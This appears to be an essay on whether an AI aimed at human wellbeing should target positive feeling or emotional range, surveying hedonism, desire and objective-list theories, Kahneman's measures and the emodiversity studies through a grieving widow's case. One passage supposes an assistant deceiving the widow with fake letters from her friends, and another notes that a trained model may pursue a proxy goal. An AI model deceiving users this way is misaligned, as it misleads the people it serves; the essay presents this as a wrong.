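# Should an AI That Aims at Human Wellbeing Target Positive Feeling or Emotional Range?

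## What does it mean for an AI to target wellbeing, and what could it aim at?

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) contrasts it with wealth, which is valuable only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* stresses the word "for". A Vermeer painting may be serene, but its serenity isn't good for the painting, and a donation to charity can be morally admirable without making the donor's life go better.

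An AI system targets wellbeing when its developers train, tune or instruct it to make people's lives go better. To do that, they need a quantity or standard to represent "better". The simplest is how good people feel. Others are how satisfied people are with their lives, whether they get what they want, how good their relationships and work are, or how wide a range of emotions they experience.

The choice already affects many people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper with contributors from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, called for AI that actively supports human flourishing as well as avoiding harm.

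Suppose a woman lost her husband two months ago. Every night she talks to an AI assistant, sometimes for ten minutes and sometimes until two in the morning. Tonight she can't decide whether to go to a lunch that her husband's old walking club is holding in his memory on Sunday, and she asks the assistant. She will probably cry in front of people, but she will also hear stories about him that she has never heard. The assistant's answer depends on what its makers built it to do.

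### How a system comes to have a target

The most direct way to make an AI target wellbeing is through its training reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. As Laukkonen and colleagues point out, this mechanism doesn't favour any particular set of values, and the preferences it learns from need not match what makes a life go well. A developer who cared about wellbeing could ask the widow on Sunday how her week had gone, rather than whether she liked the last reply, and train the model on her answer. Even with the right reward, the model might learn a different internal goal that merely correlated with it during training.

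A company can also leave the model alone and choose changes to the app by a product metric, repeatedly testing two versions and keeping the one that scores better. After enough rounds, the whole product is shaped to raise that metric, though nobody wrote it into the model. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient by people who work in AI, cites clicks and engagement as a warning, because companies measured them and built platforms that are very good at keeping people hooked. Time on a site is easy to count, but it is hard to measure whether the widow finds more meaning in her life than she did last month, especially from inside one app.

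In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) observe that wellbeing changes slowly while AI optimisation cycles run fast, so a team may have built several new versions before the effect of the first one shows. They also argue that teams can intervene in places other than the algorithm. A streaming service such as Netflix could change its autoplay feature, or the figures its board looks at when it buys programmes.

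Written rules are another option. In a method called Constitutional AI, developers write down principles, the model criticises its own answers against them, and the results become training data. Developers can also set out how a model should behave in a document called a model specification. The Gradient essay suggests that different communities could write different constitutions, each with its own picture of a good life. One advantage of rules is that they can set limits without naming anything to maximise. An assistant can comply with "Never discourage a user from seeing her friends" and still do other things, whereas "Help users feel better" gives it something to maximise.

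Finally, wellbeing could be the goal of a system far more capable than today's that acts for years with little supervision. Besides talking to the widow, which is all the present assistant can do, it might manage her money, arrange her visitors, filter her news and advise the ministry that sets her pension. Small mistakes in the target would do more harm there, because a system that is very good at raising a number may find ways to raise it that its designers didn't foresee. So a target that works tolerably in a chatbot could still be a bad one for a more powerful system.

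### Theories of what makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, a division the Happier Lives Institute credits to Derek Parfit's 1984 work. Perfectionism, the view that a good life exercises what is best in human nature, normally counts as an objective list theory. It appears separately below because it gives its own reason for what goes on the list.

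Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and that pleasure is good for us simply because it is pleasant. Jeremy Bentham measured experiences by their intensity and duration. This approach suits an engineer because it suggests a sum, but it implies that a barely sentient oyster with faint pleasures would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human being who lived to eighty. Some people accept this. John Stuart Mill instead ranked pleasures by quality as well as quantity, at some risk of no longer being a hedonist. Robert Nozick objected to hedonism by imagining an experience machine that would give you whatever experiences you most valued, for the rest of your life, without your knowing that you were plugged in. He thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because we want to do things and not only to have the experience of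 doing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that this objection is less decisive than many people think. People who care about real activities for their own sake probably get more pleasure out of life, so a hedonist can explain our reluctance to plug in as a useful habit of mind rather than evidence about value.

Desire theories say that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. What she wants has to actually happen, whether or not she feels anything when it does. A novelist on Nozick's machine therefore loses out, because she wanted to actually write the book. Economists adopted this approach because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. But some desires seem to do nothing for the person who has them. Parfit imagined a free, highly addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for it every morning, which the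 user can always satisfy. If we just add up satisfied desires, the addict's life is going very well. Defenders respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or to the desires one would have with full information. But John Rawls's brilliant mathematician knows all her options and still wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The widow presents a simpler difficulty, because she most wants her husband back and that desire can't be satisfied.

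Objective list theories name goods, such as knowledge and friendship, whose value doesn't reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants. The standard complaint is that this is élitist, because a philosopher or an AI company has no standing to tell a contented recluse that she lacks friendship. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits her only if she also enjoys it or wants it. Another is that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so one can hold a demanding view of what is good for people and also a strict liberal view that forbids interfering with them. That seems right, and it means an AI assistant could be correct that company would do the recluse good and still be wrong to arrange it without her knowledge.

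According to perfectionism, things are good for us because they perfect our nature. Aristotle argued that the characteristic activity of human beings is reasoning, and that the human good therefore lies in reasoning well, which for him meant living in accordance with the virtues. Critics reply that someone can be a fine example of humanity, brave and just, and still have a life that goes badly for her. The argument from human nature does seem to confuse being a good human being with having a good life. But Aristotle also supports his conclusion with long portraits of virtuous and vicious people, from which readers can judge which life is better to live. On a view like his, grief might be something the widow does well or badly, as well as something that happens to her.

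### What researchers measure

Psychologists work with a handful of measurable quantities, and these line up only roughly with the philosophers' theories.

Positive affect means pleasant feelings such as joy, calm and interest. Negative affect means unpleasant ones such as fear, sadness and shame. Researchers usually average the two separately, since a person can feel a lot of both. For example, a father giving his daughter her first driving lesson may be proud and terrified. Affect balance is average positive affect minus average negative affect. If a nurse averages 6 out of 10 for pleasant feelings and 2 for unpleasant ones, her balance is 4. A colleague who averages 8 and 4 has the same balance but more of both kinds of feeling.

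Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of how her life is going. A junior doctor can be tired and anxious most days and still sincerely say that her life is going just as she hoped.

Hedonic wellbeing combines feeling good with being satisfied with one's life. A retired man who enjoys his days and wouldn't change much about them has it. The term is easy to confuse with philosophical hedonism, which in Bentham's version counts only pleasure and pain. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* lists four ideas of happiness that the philosophical label covers: tranquillity, a high balance of pleasure over pain, life satisfaction, and a stable emotional condition. An AI that pursued tranquillity would behave differently from one that pursued a surplus of pleasure.

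Eudaimonic wellbeing, from Aristotle's word for the good life, means having purpose, growth, autonomy, competence and good relationships. Someone who nurses a parent through dementia may score low on hedonic measures for years but high on eudaimonic ones. Flourishing is broader and includes happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and material security.

Emotional range is the most ambiguous term, because people use it for three different things. One is the variety of emotions a person actually feels. For example, over a week one woman might feel amusement, irritation, tenderness, envy and relief in similar amounts, while her neighbour feels almost nothing but contentment. Psychologists measure this variety with an index called emodiversity, which rises with the number of different emotions a person reports and how evenly they are spread.

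Emotional range can also mean affect variability, which is how far someone's feelings swing around their own average over time. A day trader who is elated when prices rise and crushed when they fall has high variability, even if he feels only those two emotions.

It can also mean emotional capability, the emotions a person is able to feel. Suppose two men each spend a calm week at the beach. One would be terrified if his child swam out too far. The other would not, because he takes a drug that has flattened his feelings. Their diaries for the week could be identical, so an AI that saw only the diaries could not tell the men apart.

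### What the assistant tells the widow

Here is roughly how the assistant would answer the question about Sunday's lunch if it pursued each target alone.

| Target | What counts as success | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive affect tonight | She feels better by bedtime | Don't think about Sunday now; here is something funny |
| Affect balance over a year | More pleasant feeling and less unpleasant feeling across the year | Go, if seeing people will lift her later by more than the lunch hurts |
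| Life satisfaction | She judges her life to be going better | Go, if the stories will help her see the marriage as part of a good life |
| Desire satisfaction | She gets what she wants, on reflection | Work out what she wants from Sunday and from the next few years, then help her do it |
| Emodiversity | A wider and more even mix of emotions | Go, and expect gratitude, laughter and some irritation along with the sorrow |
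| Affect variability | Bigger swings around her average | Go, and look for other occasions as intense as this one |
| Emotional capability | She remains able to feel both joy and sorrow | Either is fine, unless she is staying away in order to feel nothing |
| Eudaimonic wellbeing | Stronger relationships, purpose and autonomy | Go, keep up with the club, and spend fewer nights on the phone with an AI |

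Most of these favour going, at least on some condition, but that agreement depends on the details of the case. Suppose the walking club bores her and she would come home lonelier than she left, with no benefit later on. An assistant that aimed at affect balance would tell her to stay at home, however far ahead it looked. One that aimed at emodiversity might still encourage her to go, since boredom and disappointment are emotions too. Or suppose the contented neighbour, who has lost nobody, asks the question. An assistant that aimed at emodiversity would have a reason to bring some sadness into her week, while one that aimed at affect balance would have no reason to do so unless the sadness led to enough good feeling later to outweigh it.

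The first two rows of the table are both about feeling good, but they also differ from each other, mostly in how far ahead the assistant looks, whether to bedtime or to next winter. Some of people's distaste for an AI that aims at good feeling is probably distaste for the short horizon. A developer who trains on ratings that users give at the end of each conversation has chosen that horizon, perhaps without noticing.

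## What is the best case for aiming at positive feeling?

Suppose the assistant aims at how the widow feels over all the years she has left, so that a bad night in March counts as much as a good afternoon next summer. That is a much better target than cheering her up by bedtime, and some philosophers think that nothing else matters for her wellbeing.

### Why feeling might be all that matters

Bentham called pleasure and pain our "sovereign masters" and thought they determine both what we do and what we ought to do. Recent hedonists claim less. Roger Crisp's draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003) defends hedonism only as an account of what is good for a person. On this view, people can still want things other than pleasure, and beauty or justice can have value apart from making anyone's life better.

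Pleasure here covers more than thrills and bodily comfort. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) uses the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's definition of pleasure as feeling that an intelligent being who has it finds, at least implicitly, desirable. This includes being absorbed in a crossword and enjoying a quiet house after the children have gone to bed. It is hard to say what such experiences share. In a draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), Crisp proposed that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it, while she is having it, because of how it feels. In the published version, he defended the older view that enjoyment has a feeling tone of its own. Singer and de Lazari-Radek now concede that he may be right, but they see a problem with this view. If pleasure is just one kind of feeling, some people might not want it, and then it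 is unclear why it would be good for them. On either view, a developer can't measure pleasure by counting what people go back to, since someone can keep wanting the next video without enjoying any of them.

Crisp defends hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only good, by asking us to imagine a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, acts bravely and kindly, and runs her own life, but enjoys none of it. It is hard to see how this life is good for her, even if her work benefits others. This is a good argument that enjoyment matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that enjoyment is enough. Someone who holds the hybrid view, that friendship or achievement benefits us only when we enjoy it, can agree about this woman and still reject hedonism.

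*Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, an essay on Utilitarianism.net, offers another argument, which starts from the claim that introspection is a reliable guide to what experience is like. A man who could easily be wrong about whether his colleagues respect him is still unlikely to be wrong about whether his tooth hurts. The controversial step is from knowing what an experience is like to judging it good or bad, though when a toothache is severe enough, its badness seems to be part of how it feels.

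Singer and de Lazari-Radek also argue by elimination. According to a review of their book *The Point of View of the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they reject desire theories and objective lists and conclude that, if no satisfactory desire theory exists, Sidgwick's hedonism is the most plausible alternative. Readers who find those theories more plausible than Singer and de Lazari-Radek do have less reason to accept this conclusion.

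Hedonists can at least partly answer the objection that an oyster, if it lived long enough, would have a better life than a human because its faint pleasures would add up to more. Crisp, who invented the case with the composer Haydn as the human, imagines a woman who has drunk an ice-cold lemonade on a hot day and has just finished *Pride and Prejudice*. She might say that no amount of lemonade could give her what she enjoyed in the novel. If so, a hedonist can rank Haydn's pleasures above any quantity of the oyster's without appealing to any good other than enjoyment. But Crisp accepts that if someone altered her desires so that she wanted oyster pleasures more strongly than she now wants anything, the oyster life would be better for her. That concession matters a great deal for an AI that can shape what people enjoy.

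### Adding up the moments

An engineer needs a way to measure wellbeing as well as a theory of it. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) worked out when it makes sense to add up feelings over time. They start from "instant utility", which is how good or bad a moment feels, with zero meaning neither, and distinguish it from the utility that economists infer from choices. For example, a man with profound amnesia might own two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them, so an economist couldn't tell from his choices which one hurts him.

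They then propose some conditions on the total for a whole episode. Adding a neutral stretch shouldn't change it. Making a moment feel better should never lower it. Replacing one stretch with a better one should raise it, whatever comes before or after. Kahneman and colleagues prove that these conditions hold exactly when we rank episodes by the integral over time of some rising function of instant utility, with neutral moments counting as zero. If the differences between ratings are also meaningful, so that going from 1 to 2 is as big an improvement as going from 5 to 6, we can integrate the ratings themselves:

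Total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Objective happiness = (1/T) ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is how the person feels at time t, and T is the length of the period. Kahneman (1999) calls the average "objective happiness" in the paper of that name. The ratings are subjective, but they are combined by an objective rule. The total and the average rank periods of equal length the same way.

We can rate how the widow feels on Sunday from noon to eight on a scale from −10 to 10. At the lunch she has one dreadful hour at −5, when everybody cries, and then seven subdued hours at −1. At home she would have eight hours at −2.

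| | She goes | She stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −12 | −16 |
| Objective happiness | −1.5 | −2 |
| Average of worst moment and last moment | −3 | −2 |

Going has the higher integral. The last row reflects how people remember experiences. In a study of colonoscopies that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients rated their discomfort every minute and later judged the whole procedure. Their later judgments correlated 0.67 with the average of the worst and final ratings, but only 0.03 with the procedure's length, even though length varied widely.

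People also use these memories to make choices. In one trial, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

If the widow remembers Sunday in this way, she will rate it −3 if she went and −2 if she stayed at home. A developer who asks her that night how her day was, and trains the assistant on her answers, will teach it to keep her at home even though she would have felt better if she had gone. Hedonists therefore have a good reason to sample feelings as they happen, though the experiments used episodes lasting minutes, and people may remember a whole afternoon differently.

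However, this result depends on how the ratings are converted into scores. If an hour at −5 is twelve times as bad as an hour at −1, the lunch scores −19 and staying at home scores higher. The theorem doesn't determine which conversion is right. Kahneman and colleagues also state that they aren't endorsing Bentham, and that the method applies only once someone has decided, on other grounds, to judge by feeling.

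One person's 6 can apparently be compared with another's to a useful degree, at least for pain during a colonoscopy, where patients' ratings correlated 0.67 with their doctors'. Doctors can see a patient wince, though, and it would be harder to compare the contentment of two reserved men. Other measures have this problem too, and perhaps worse. Kahneman and Riis point out in *Living, and thinking about it* that life satisfaction differs between the French and Americans by about as much as it does between employed and unemployed Americans, and they find it hard to believe that French and American feelings actually differ that much. They also cite a study in which Japanese-American students reported lower wellbeing than white students when looking back, but about the same when reporting their feelings at the time.

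Momentary feeling also depends on things an assistant could help with. Kahneman and Riis report a survey in which 1,018 working women in Texas reconstructed the previous day episode by episode. On a scale from 0 to 6, their enjoyment averaged 4.68 when socialising with friends, 2.97 when commuting alone and 2.15 when dealing only with the boss. Income was almost uncorrelated with enjoyment over the day (0.05) and somewhat more correlated with life satisfaction (0.20). An assistant that used these findings would put less effort into raising the widow's income and more into getting her out to see people.

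Kahneman later moved away from objective happiness. With Riis, he withdrew his earlier claim that people's overall judgments of their lives are merely flawed measures of it, because people care deeply about the story of their lives. In a Conversations with Tyler interview, he said he left the field partly because people seem to want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives rather than to maximise their experience. A hedonist can rightly reply that people often want things that aren't best for them, but a company that makes this reply is overruling what its users want.

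### Does feeling good bring other benefits?

If positive feeling also makes people healthier, kinder and better at their work, an AI could improve much of the rest of their wellbeing by aiming at it. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener concluded that happiness often precedes success as well as following from it. They combined studies that compared people at one time, studies that followed people for years, and experiments that put people in a good mood. A possible explanation is Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory, which holds that pleasant emotions widen the range of things a person notices and considers doing. Over time, the resulting play, exploration and conversation would build skills and friendships that outlast the mood. This is plausible, but a long study can miss something that causes both the happiness and the success, and an experiment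 that lifts someone's mood for ten minutes can't show much about the effects of being happier for years.

Mortality is a useful test because the outcome is unambiguous. *Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?* (Liu, Floud and colleagues, 2016) used data from the Million Women Study, which recruited women through breast screening in England and Scotland. The main analysis covered 719,671 women with a median age of 59 who did not have heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease or cancer. When asked how often they felt happy, 39% said most of the time, 44% said usually, and 17% said sometimes, rarely or never. Over about ten years, 31,531 of the 719,671 women died.

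When adjusted only for age, the death rate was 29% higher among the unhappy women than among those who were happy most of the time. Adjusting also for how healthy the women had rated themselves at the start reduced the difference to 2%, which could easily be chance. With smoking, deprivation, weight, treatment for depression or anxiety and other factors included, the ratio of the unhappy women's death rate to the happy women's was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.01. Illness seems to have made women unhappy and also raised their death rate.

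That is strong evidence against a direct effect of any size, at least in middle-aged British women. An indirect effect is still possible. If unhappiness leads some women to smoke, then adjusting for smoking removes part of the harm from the estimate, and Liu and colleagues accept that smoking might mediate some of the association. The same concern applies to *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people*, which covers a smaller cohort with 1,337 deaths. In that cohort, each one-point increase on a five-point happiness scale was associated with a 15% lower death rate before the main adjustments and with no significant difference after all of them. But adjusting for psychological health shrank the association more than any other single adjustment, and psychological health overlaps with happiness.

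None of this counts against hedonism as a theory of wellbeing, since ten happy years are better than ten unhappy ones even if happiness doesn't lengthen life. But it gives developers less reason to expect that an AI that targets mood will also improve health. An assistant that cares how long the widow lives should ask about the lump she mentioned in passing, even if the question upsets her.

### The experience machine

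Nozick's experience machine is still the best-known objection to hedonism. He thought we want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with a reality that people didn't make. Crisp compares two lives instead of asking whether we would plug in. One woman writes a great novel, loves her friends and makes discoveries, and enjoys it all. Another has spent her whole life on a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences. According to hedonism, their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from that.

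Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, makes a similar objection about pills. A futurist told him that drugs would one day supply the joy of scientific discovery, and that real discovery wouldn't be able to compete. Yudkowsky replied that he would make sure never to take them. He grants that a discovery nobody enjoyed would be missing something, but he wants the discovery as well as the joy. He also cares whether people reach a good future by their own efforts or because something more powerful has quietly arranged it for them. Nozick imagined neuroscientists giving someone the experiences of a life they weren't living. A more realistic way for this to happen is through a capable AI that manages a person's news, visitors and messages.

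The most common reply is that our reluctance to plug into the experience machine is poor evidence about what is good for us. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists distortions that critics suspect, including fear that the machine will break down, guilt about abandoning one's family, and status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has. Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias by asking people to imagine that they were already on a machine and could leave for their real lives. Someone who cares above all about reality should want to leave, but many chose to stay. Dan Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent time in both kinds of life, and they were much more willing to pick the machine than people are in Nozick's version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses an "expertise objection" to such studies, which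 holds that the judgments of trained philosophers should count for more than those of survey participants, though philosophers may have status quo bias too.

These experiments weaken the argument from "I wouldn't plug in". They do much less to weaken Crisp's comparison of the two women, because neither woman has to give up a life she is used to. Crisp's reply to the comparison is partly that caring about real activities is a useful habit for anyone who wants pleasure. He also suggests that our high regard for achievement may be left over from hunter-gatherer bands that rewarded good hunters with food and status. But evolution explains our love of pleasure at least as well. Crisp answers that pleasure's value depends less on culture and other people's opinions, but this only partly meets the objection.

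More recently Crisp, in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, called the machine a distraction. Imagine a shared virtual world where people make real choices and form real friendships, and where climbing Kilimanjaro takes as much planning and nerve as it does in Tanzania. Perhaps those lives lack nothing. If so, it doesn't matter in itself whether a life is lived inside a computer, and the question is whether anything besides pleasure is good for us. This seems right, but it doesn't justify an AI that deceives people. Suppose the widow's old friends stop writing, and the assistant sends her warm letters in their names. She never finds out and feels just as she would if the letters were real, but something has still gone badly wrong for her.

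Fred Feldman's adjusted hedonism tries to accommodate cases like this one. He treats pleasure mainly as an attitude, that of being pleased that something is so. One version of his theory gives pleasure less weight when the thing isn't so. If the widow gets 10 units of pleasure from believing that her friends miss her, and false pleasures count at a tenth, the letters are worth 1. Another version discounts pleasure in things that don't deserve it, such as a rival's humiliation. Critics object that value now depends partly on truth and desert, so the theory is hedonist mostly in name. I don't think a developer needs to care about the name. In practice, though, an AI with this target would have to know which of a person's pleasures rest on false beliefs, which mood diaries don't record. A rule against deceiving the widow would deal with the letters more simply.

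### Relieving agony and maximising pleasure

The case for aiming at positive feeling is strongest when someone is suffering terribly. Cardinal Newman held that it would be less bad for all mankind to suffer the most extreme agony than for one person to commit one venial sin. Singer and de Lazari-Radek call this view horrific because of its indifference to agony, and one needn't be a hedonist to agree. A man with a kidney stone wants the pain to stop, so desire theorists will want to help him, and objective list theorists don't count his pain as a good. The experience machine objection doesn't apply here, because morphine relieves his pain without replacing his real friends with simulated ones.

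This doesn't imply that we should maximize pleasure. Sidgwick would have linked the two, because he treated pain as negative pleasure on a single scale. Singer and de Lazari-Radek used to agree, but they are now unsure, after the philosopher Adam Shriver argued from neuroscience that pleasure and pain differ greatly in where they occur in the brain and how they relate to motivation. If there are two scales, then affect balance, which subtracts one from the other, requires a way to convert between them, and no questionnaire provides one.

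Even on a single scale, an average can hide agony. Suppose one patient spends 100 waking hours at a steady 1, and another spends 90 hours at 2 and 10 hours at −8. Both average exactly 1, so an AI that aimed at objective happiness would have no reason to prefer either patient's experience. A developer could instead track the time people spend below some level, such as 0, much as Kahneman and Riis suggest comparing how long rich and poor people spend at the bottom of the scale. An AI with that target would help the second patient first and do nothing more for the first, whereas an AI that maximised pleasure would keep trying to raise both patients' scores.

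An AI with such a target should still let people refuse relief. It should offer relief to a woman in labour, for example, but accept her answer if she turns down an epidural. The target also needs a threshold of severity. The argument from agony covers kidney stones and the worst depressions, but it doesn't obviously cover an hour of crying at a memorial lunch, and it falls well short of justifying the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to abolish all suffering.

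## Do people with a wider range of emotions do better?

Pearce's proposal would rid the world of fear, grief, shame and envy. Some psychologists think people would be worse off without these feelings, because a varied emotional life is healthier than a uniformly pleasant one. If they are right, an AI that aimed at affect balance would miss the importance of variety, because it would consider only averages.

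### Two arguments for range

*Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem* (Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) compares a person's emotions to the species in an ecosystem. A single predator can't wipe out a forest that contains many species, and perhaps a single emotion is less likely to take over the life of someone who feels many. For example, months of sadness might lead to depression, but a man who is angry as well as sad might not withdraw completely from other people, even though anger is unpleasant too. People also quickly get used to any one pleasure, so a mixture of amusement, pride and gratitude may keep its appeal longer than amusement alone.

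Quoidbach and colleagues also suggest that specific emotions help people decide what to do. A man who just "feels bad" after a phone call with his brother has little to help him choose a response. If he knows he feels guilty, he can apologise, and if he knows he feels angry, he can explain why. Or perhaps people who report many emotions are more self-aware and live more authentically. In that case variety would be a sign of a good life rather than a cause, and adding more emotions to someone's week wouldn't help. Quoidbach and colleagues say their data can't show which of these explanations is right.

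The philosopher Martha Nussbaum values range on different grounds. Her list of central human capabilities, which a decent society should make possible for everyone, includes being able to love people, to grieve when they are gone, and to feel longing, gratitude and justified anger. She is concerned with whether people can feel these emotions, not how often they do. A man who has had no reason to be angry all year still has the capability if he would be angry when a landlord cheated his mother. She also does not think that more of every emotion is better, since she writes in the same entry that fear and anxiety should not blight a person's emotional development.

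### How the emodiversity index works

Nearly all the evidence is about frequency. To measure emodiversity, Quoidbach and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use for biodiversity, Shannon's entropy:

Emodiversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's emotional experience that consists of emotion i, and the sum runs over all the emotions she felt. Quoidbach and colleagues introduce the idea with three people who each have three emotional moments in a day. If we apply the formula to them, we get these scores:

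| Person | Emotional moments | Pleasant minus unpleasant | Emodiversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joy, joy, joy | 3 | 0 |
| B | Joy, joy, contentment | 3 | 0.64 |
| C | Joy, joy, anxiety | 1 | 0.64 |

A scores 0 because joy makes up her whole day, so p is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. For B, joy has a share of 2/3 and contentment has 1/3, which add 0.27 and 0.37 to the score. C gets the same score as B because the formula does not depend on whether an emotion is pleasant. Researchers therefore often calculate separate scores for positive and negative emotions.

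The formula also leaves out how much a person feels. People rate how often they feel each emotion on a list, from 0 for "never" to 4 for "most of the time", and each emotion's share is its rating divided by the total. Someone who gives all 18 emotions on a list the same nonzero rating gets the maximum score, ln 18, or about 2.89. A person who rarely feels each of the 18 therefore gets the same score as a person who feels each of them most of the time.

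### The 2014 studies

For their first study, Quoidbach and colleagues recruited 35,844 people, mostly French and 79% women, through the website of a television series about happiness. The participants rated nine positive and nine negative emotions and filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with higher emodiversity were slightly less depressed, even with average positive and negative emotion held constant. The standardised coefficient was −0.07, so people one standard deviation higher in emodiversity scored 0.07 standard deviations lower in depression. Average positive and negative emotion were much stronger predictors, with coefficients of −0.36 and 0.55. Emodiversity accounted for about 1% of the variance in depression.

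The variety of negative emotions mattered more for people who felt a lot of negative emotion (−0.33) than for people who felt little (−0.06). That fits the idea that variety prevents one bad feeling from taking over. But depression consists largely of a few particular feelings, such as sadness and guilt, so a depressed person's answers would probably be concentrated on those feelings even if variety offered no protection. Quoidbach and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem.

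Their second study therefore looked at physical health. A Belgian health insurer sent a questionnaire to 10,000 members, 13% of whom replied, and the analysis covered 1,273 people. The insurer supplied records of their doctor's visits, days in hospital and medication over the previous eleven years. With average emotions held constant, people with higher emodiversity had fewer visits (−0.13), fewer hospital days (−0.14) and less medication (−0.17). On average, emodiversity was associated with health about as strongly as exercise was, while average positive emotion had no association with health.

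Those results are more impressive, but other comparisons in the study give reason for caution. Smoking had almost no relationship with health in these data, and people who ate healthily went to the doctor more often, presumably because some of them had changed their diets when they became ill. Illness can also change what people feel. The health records covered the years before the survey, so someone who had spent much of that time in hospital may have had fewer occasions for pride or amusement before answering it.

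### Is the effect a statistical artefact?

Brown and Coyne (2017), in *Emodiversity*, reanalysed both studies and concluded that there might be no real effect. For one study, they argued that Quoidbach and colleagues should have entered average emotions into the regression first and then checked how much emodiversity added (a hierarchical regression). For the other, they attributed the result to suppression, where a variable seems to predict an outcome only because an overlapping variable is in the same equation.

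They also objected to the formula, because an ecologist can count any number of beetles and doesn't decide beforehand how many species there will be, while a researcher using a questionnaire chooses the emotions and limits each rating to a maximum of 4. In a 2018 reply, *Robust, Replicable, and Theoretically-Grounded*, Quoidbach, Mikolajczak and colleagues defended both the measure and the findings. They pointed out that psychologists had used the same formula for many other purposes, and in a new survey they again found that people with more varied negative emotions were in better physical health.

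The dispute seems unsettled, partly because emodiversity and average emotion are so hard to separate. Someone who feels more negative emotion will usually rate more of the listed emotions above zero, which also raises their emodiversity. *Emodiversity, Health, and Well-Being in the Midlife in the United States* (Urban-Wojcik, Mumford and colleagues, 2022), a large American study, found a correlation of 0.86 between average negative affect and negative emodiversity. Most people who are high on one are high on the other, so an analysis that holds the average constant depends on the unusual people who aren't.

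Suppose one woman is lonely most of the time and feels no other negative emotion, so she rates loneliness 4 and everything else 0. Another is occasionally lonely, irritable, nervous and ashamed, and rates each of these 1. Their averages are identical, but the first woman's emodiversity is 0 and the second's is 1.39. If the second woman is healthier, variety may have protected her, or being lonely most of the time may just be more than four times as bad as being lonely occasionally. At a fixed average, more variety means that no single emotion is very frequent, so we can't tell from the regression which of the two matters.

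### Positive and negative variety in later studies

The American study followed 2,788 adults, with an average age of 54, who reported their emotions once a day for eight days. Urban-Wojcik and colleagues expected both kinds of variety to go with better health. People with more varied positive emotions had fewer symptoms of anxiety, fewer physical symptoms such as headaches and, on one of two questionnaires, fewer symptoms of depression. But people with more varied negative emotions had more symptoms of all three kinds, the opposite of what the 2014 studies found. Adding both kinds of emodiversity to an analysis that already included average emotions raised the explained variance in depression from 31% to 34%. Neither kind helped predict eudaimonic wellbeing.

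The one exception was that people with a greater variety of negative emotions did better on tests of executive functioning, which covers skills such as switching between tasks. However, this association disappeared when Urban-Wojcik and colleagues left average negative affect out of the model, so it may be another case of suppression. They also cite work by Grossmann, Oakes and Santos that linked emodiversity to wiser reasoning about social situations. That result is relevant to defenders of range because they needn't claim that variety makes people feel better.

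The two research teams got opposite results for negative emotions because they used different lists of emotions. The American list included feeling worthless, feeling hopeless and being "so sad nothing could cheer you up", and someone who ticks several of these is more or less reporting depression. The American participants also rated their emotions on single days, while the European participants rated their emotions in general.

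Urban-Wojcik and colleagues scored each day separately and then averaged the scores, which could change what a high score means. Suppose one man feels only anger on Monday, only sadness on Tuesday, only shame on Wednesday and only fear on Thursday, while another feels all four equally each day. Both men score 1.39 over the whole period, but averaging their daily scores gives the first man 0 and the second 1.39. A high daily average may therefore partly reflect days when several things go wrong at once, or when a person can't tell what he is feeling. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two methods gave fairly similar results for negative emotions in these data, with a correlation of 0.76.

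Research on younger people is also mixed. In *Emodiversity Among U.S. Emerging Adults*, Wright, Jones and Johnson (2026) surveyed 1,411 students. Those with more varied positive emotions did better on eight of ten measures of health and wellbeing. But when compared with students who had the same average level of positive emotion, they reported more stress, anxiety and loneliness. Wright and colleagues attribute the reversal to statistical suppression and still present the study as support for positive emodiversity, which is a generous reading. Students with more varied negative emotions had less anxiety but more conflict with other people.

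The researchers also surveyed 274 students and followed up three months later, when 47 didn't respond. Positive emodiversity at the start predicted none of the later outcomes after accounting for average positive emotion and each student's starting level on those outcomes. Negative emodiversity predicted higher life satisfaction and less depression and anxiety. This is some of the better evidence for negative emodiversity, because students' moods on the day of the survey are less likely to explain a prediction over time.

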